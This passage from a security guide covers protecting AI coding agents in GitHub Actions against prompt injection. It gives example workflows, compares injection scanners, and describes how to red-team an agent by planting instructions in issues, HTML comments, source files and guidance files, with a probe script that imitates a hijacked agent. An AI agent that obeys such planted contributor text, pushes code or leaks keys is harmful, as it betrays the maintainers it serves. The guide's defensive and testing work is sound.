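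zizmor would still report this workflow because of its trigger, and its documentation rejects the common advice that `pull_request_target` is safe if the job never executes the contributor's code. It points out that an attacker can get code to run indirectly, for instance through environment variables, or replace a file with a link to the runner's credentials. Saving the change as one text file prevents the trick with links, because the contributor's files never exist on the runner. The objection is a good reason not to add steps that unpack, build or format the contribution later.

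This design stops attacks that depend on a contributor's guidance file, a stored Git credential or a write token. It doesn't stop a contributor from persuading the agent that bad code is fine, so a person has to review every change as carefully as if the agent had not reviewed it. A flaw in Codex Action's protection of the model key could also expose the key, so the key needs its own low limit. If abuse becomes a problem, adding a required reviewer to the `pr-review` environment makes every run wait for approval, without a change to the workflow file.

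Contributors get plain-text comments a few minutes after each push, without suggested edits they can accept with a click. A very large change fails the size check and gets no comments. The agent can't run the tests, so it will miss some bugs that a reviewer with a full copy of the code would find.

### A coding agent that maintainers summon

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:              # GitHub requires write access
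    inputs:
      task: { type: string, required: true }
      commit: { type: string, required: true }  # full hash, already read
permissions: {}
jobs:
  code:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 30
    environment: coding-agent
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: step-security/harden-runner@HASH
        with:
          egress-policy: block
          disable-sudo-and-containers: true
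          allowed-endpoints: >    # plus the hosts an audit run reveals
            api.anthropic.com:443
            api.github.com:443
            github.com:443
            registry.npmjs.org:443
      - uses: actions/checkout@HASH
        with:
          ref: ${{ inputs.commit }}
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@HASH
        with:
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.CODING_KEY }}
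          github_token: ${{ github.token }}     # read-only here
          prompt: ${{ inputs.task }}
          claude_args: --allowedTools "Edit,Write,Bash"
      - env:
          START: ${{ inputs.commit }}
        run: |
          git add -A
          git diff --cached --binary "$START" > "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@HASH
        with:
          name: patch
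          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/change.patch
  push:
    needs: code
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@HASH
        with:
          ref: ${{ inputs.commit }}
          persist-credentials: true   # needed to push; no agent runs here
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@HASH
        with:
          name: patch
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/patch
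      - run: |
          git apply --index "$RUNNER_TEMP/patch/change.patch"
          # stop if the agent changed workflows or guidance
          git diff --cached --quiet -- .github .claude .mcp.json ':(glob)**/CLAUDE.md'
          git config user.name "coding-agent"
          git config user.email "coding-agent@example.com"
          git commit -m "Change proposed by the coding agent"
          git push origin "HEAD:refs/heads/agent/$GITHUB_RUN_ID"
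```

A maintainer starts the run from a form on GitHub. This takes longer than mentioning the agent in a comment, but GitHub itself checks the caller, and the maintainer can describe the bug in their own words instead of giving the agent a stranger's text. Wang and colleagues reported that outsiders could reach a general-purpose Claude workflow in the xtuner project through comments, and the project's maintainers have fixed it. A job with `actions: write` can also start the form-based workflow, so no other agent's job should have that permission.

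The agent gets an unrestricted shell because it has to run tests, and a test can execute any code. Protection comes from controls outside the shell: a read-only token, a network filter and a second job that applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository.

The workflow pushes a branch but doesn't open a pull request. GitHub doesn't start new workflows for a push made with the GITHUB_TOKEN, so the new code doesn't run until a maintainer opens the pull request. That run can receive secrets because the branch belongs to the project, so the maintainer has to read the change on GitHub's comparison page before opening the pull request.

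The design keeps outsiders from starting the agent and keeps a hijacked agent from pushing to the main branch or sending data directly to an unlisted server. The project accepts the risk that the agent may write a subtle flaw that the reviewer misses, or leak its model key through a permitted site such as GitHub. If the chosen commit comes from a fork, the contributor controls its tests and CLAUDE.md, so the maintainer has to read those files before starting the run or restore CLAUDE.md from the main branch.

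Outside contributors can't use this agent, but they may notice that a maintainer responds to their bug report with a branch instead of a question.

### The order for a project with little time

A small project should start with changes that take minutes and need no upkeep:

1. List the agent workflows that outsiders can start. For everything except triage, restore the caller check, which in Claude Code Action and Codex Action means deleting a wildcard. Disable any open workflow whose agent has both a shell and a valuable secret until it has a safer design.
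2. Add a `permissions` block to each agent workflow, set `persist-credentials: false`, and update the agent action.
3. Give each agent its own model key with a spending limit, and stop release jobs from using the build cache.
4. Make review agents load guidance only from the base branch.
5. Split the workflows that must stay open to outsiders into an analysis job and a write job.
6. Add a network filter, and approval gates for the runs that still seem too risky.

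The first three steps work regardless of what the model does or whether a maintainer is paying attention. Turning off stored credentials also broke no ordinary tasks in GitInject's tests. Splitting a workflow comes later because somebody has to write and test the script for the write job, and the first step has already closed the most dangerous workflows. Network filters and approval gates come last because somebody has to keep updating the lists and approving runs. A project that runs agents on its own persistent machines should move the agents to hosted runners before anything else.

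Maintainers should also turn on private vulnerability reporting, which takes about a minute. Of the 187 previously unknown flaws that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private reporting channel available, so the researchers had to ask the maintainers for one before sharing any details.

### What scanners find

Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four other tools on the same 13,392 workflows. Two of the tools look for prompt injection. Prompt Injection Scanner searches for AI-related keywords near untrusted text. Aikido's rules for the pattern matcher Opengrep mainly check for outsiders' text placed directly in a prompt. The other two, Argus and CodeQL, trace data through workflows in general, so the researchers configured them to recognize which inputs of agent actions are prompts.

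| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases covered (of 496) | Share of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| Opengrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |

The comparison favours TaintAWI because the 496 cases are ones it reported and the researchers confirmed, so it can't miss any of them. To look for misses, the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws. The four tools raised roughly 5,700 such alerts. If the same rate held for all of them, TaintAWI would have missed about 190 cases, though the true number is probably lower because several tools can flag the same workflow.

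Most of the gap comes from Prompt-to-Script flaws. The other tools found none of these because they don't follow an agent's output into a later script, and the researchers didn't give Argus and CodeQL rules for tracking agent output. TaintAWI itself covered only 103 cases when the researchers switched off its rule for agent output. The other tools found between two-thirds and three-quarters of the cases of direct injection into an agent's prompt, but a maintainer would have had to sort through many more alerts.

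A project with a handful of workflows can do much of this by hand. For each agent, a maintainer can trace where outsiders' text enters the prompt and where the agent's answer goes next. The trace has to include environment variables, because Google's scheduled triage example passed issues to Gemini through one, and a search for issue fields inside the prompt would not find it. Trail of Bits, a security company, publishes instructions for an AI assistant that cover this check, along with triggers, sandbox settings and lists of permitted users. The instructions are for reviewing the workflow files, not for testing a running workflow.

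zizmor checks the configuration around the agent. As of August 2026, none of its audits dealt with prompts or agents, and zizmor's *Release Notes* show none added in versions 1.18 to 1.29. It would not object to a wildcard in `allow-users`. It does detect excessive permissions, stored Git credentials, actions without a fixed hash, and GitHub App tokens that cover every repository. It can also catch a caller check that doesn't work:

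```yaml
if: |
  ${{ github.event.comment.author_association == 'OWNER' }}
```

This condition lets everyone through. The `|` adds a line break after the expression, so GitHub receives "false" followed by a line break, which it treats as true. Removing the `${{` and `}}` fixes it. zizmor also warns about conditions that check `github.actor` for a trusted bot, because on a pull request that value names the last account to act, which may not be the author of the code. Checking `github.actor` against a list of trusted people has the same problem.

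Some of zizmor's useful checks are off by default. Its strictest mode, "auditor", also reports secrets stored outside an environment and every expression pasted into a script. The second check would flag the flaw in GitHub's issue-summary template, although zizmor does not detect that a model wrote the text. Projects should skip version 1.27.0, which printed GitHub credentials in its own log.

In July, GitHub added a check for prompt injection to CodeQL, its code analysis engine. GitHub's announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) describes the check as a query for JavaScript and TypeScript, so it examines application code, not the prompts in workflow files.

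In October, GitHub extended AI Scan from pull requests to whole repositories. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) says the preview can find problems that rule-based analysis misses, including in languages CodeQL already covers. The pull request version checks for problems including unsafely built shell commands and unpinned actions. A third feature, "Scan for AI applications", checks for prompt injection and has its own switch. Maintainers shouldn't assume that any of these covers their agent workflows. They can test this by adding a known mistake to a test repository and seeing whether the scan reports it. Scans use metered AI credits. Findings on pull requests can't block a merge, so a risky edit can still be merged if nobody reads them.

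### Testing in a throwaway repository

A scanner reads only the workflow files, so it can't show what the agent can reach on a live runner. Aikido reproduced its PromptPwnd attack in a private test environment without real tokens, and maintainers can test their own workflows in much the same way.

The test repository should belong to a separate account or organisation, because a new repository in the project's own organisation may inherit that organisation's secrets. Every secret in it should be a fake marker value, except for a model key with a spending limit of a few dollars. A private repository keeps strangers out, but GitHub applies different rules to forks and environments in private repositories. The final test of who can start the agent therefore needs a public repository, which the maintainers should keep public only briefly.

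It makes sense to test the boundaries before the model. A maintainer can replace the agent step with a script that behaves like a hijacked agent:

```yaml
- run: |
    if git push origin HEAD:refs/heads/probe; then echo "PROBLEM: can push"; fi
    if curl -sS -m 5 https://example.com > /dev/null; then echo "PROBLEM: open network"; fi
```

The script should run where the agent's commands would run, including inside any container or sandbox. It can also search for the marker values. To test the write job, the maintainer can replace the model's answer with an unknown label, an empty reply, a very long reply, or a reply containing a quotation mark, and confirm that nothing unexpected changes on GitHub. These tests give the same result every time, unlike tests of a model.

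Next, to test the agent itself, a colleague without write access opens issues and pull requests that ask it to include an agreed nonsense word in its answer. The request should appear in each place the agent might read: the title, the body, an HTML comment, a changed source file and a new guidance file. If the word appears in the answer, text from that place can steer the agent. The colleague should also edit an issue after the run starts and push a new commit after an approval, to see which version the agent reads. Afterwards, the maintainers revoke the key and delete the repository.

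Pinning an action to a hash makes it easier to see when the tests need repeating, because updates arrive as pull requests from a tool such as Dependabot. Dependabot waits three days by default before proposing a new release, and zizmor recommends seven, so that others have time to discover a compromised version. Security fixes for the agent can't always wait that long, so someone has to follow the vendor's releases. Some actions download the newest version of their tool each time they start, so the agent can change even if the hash stays the same.
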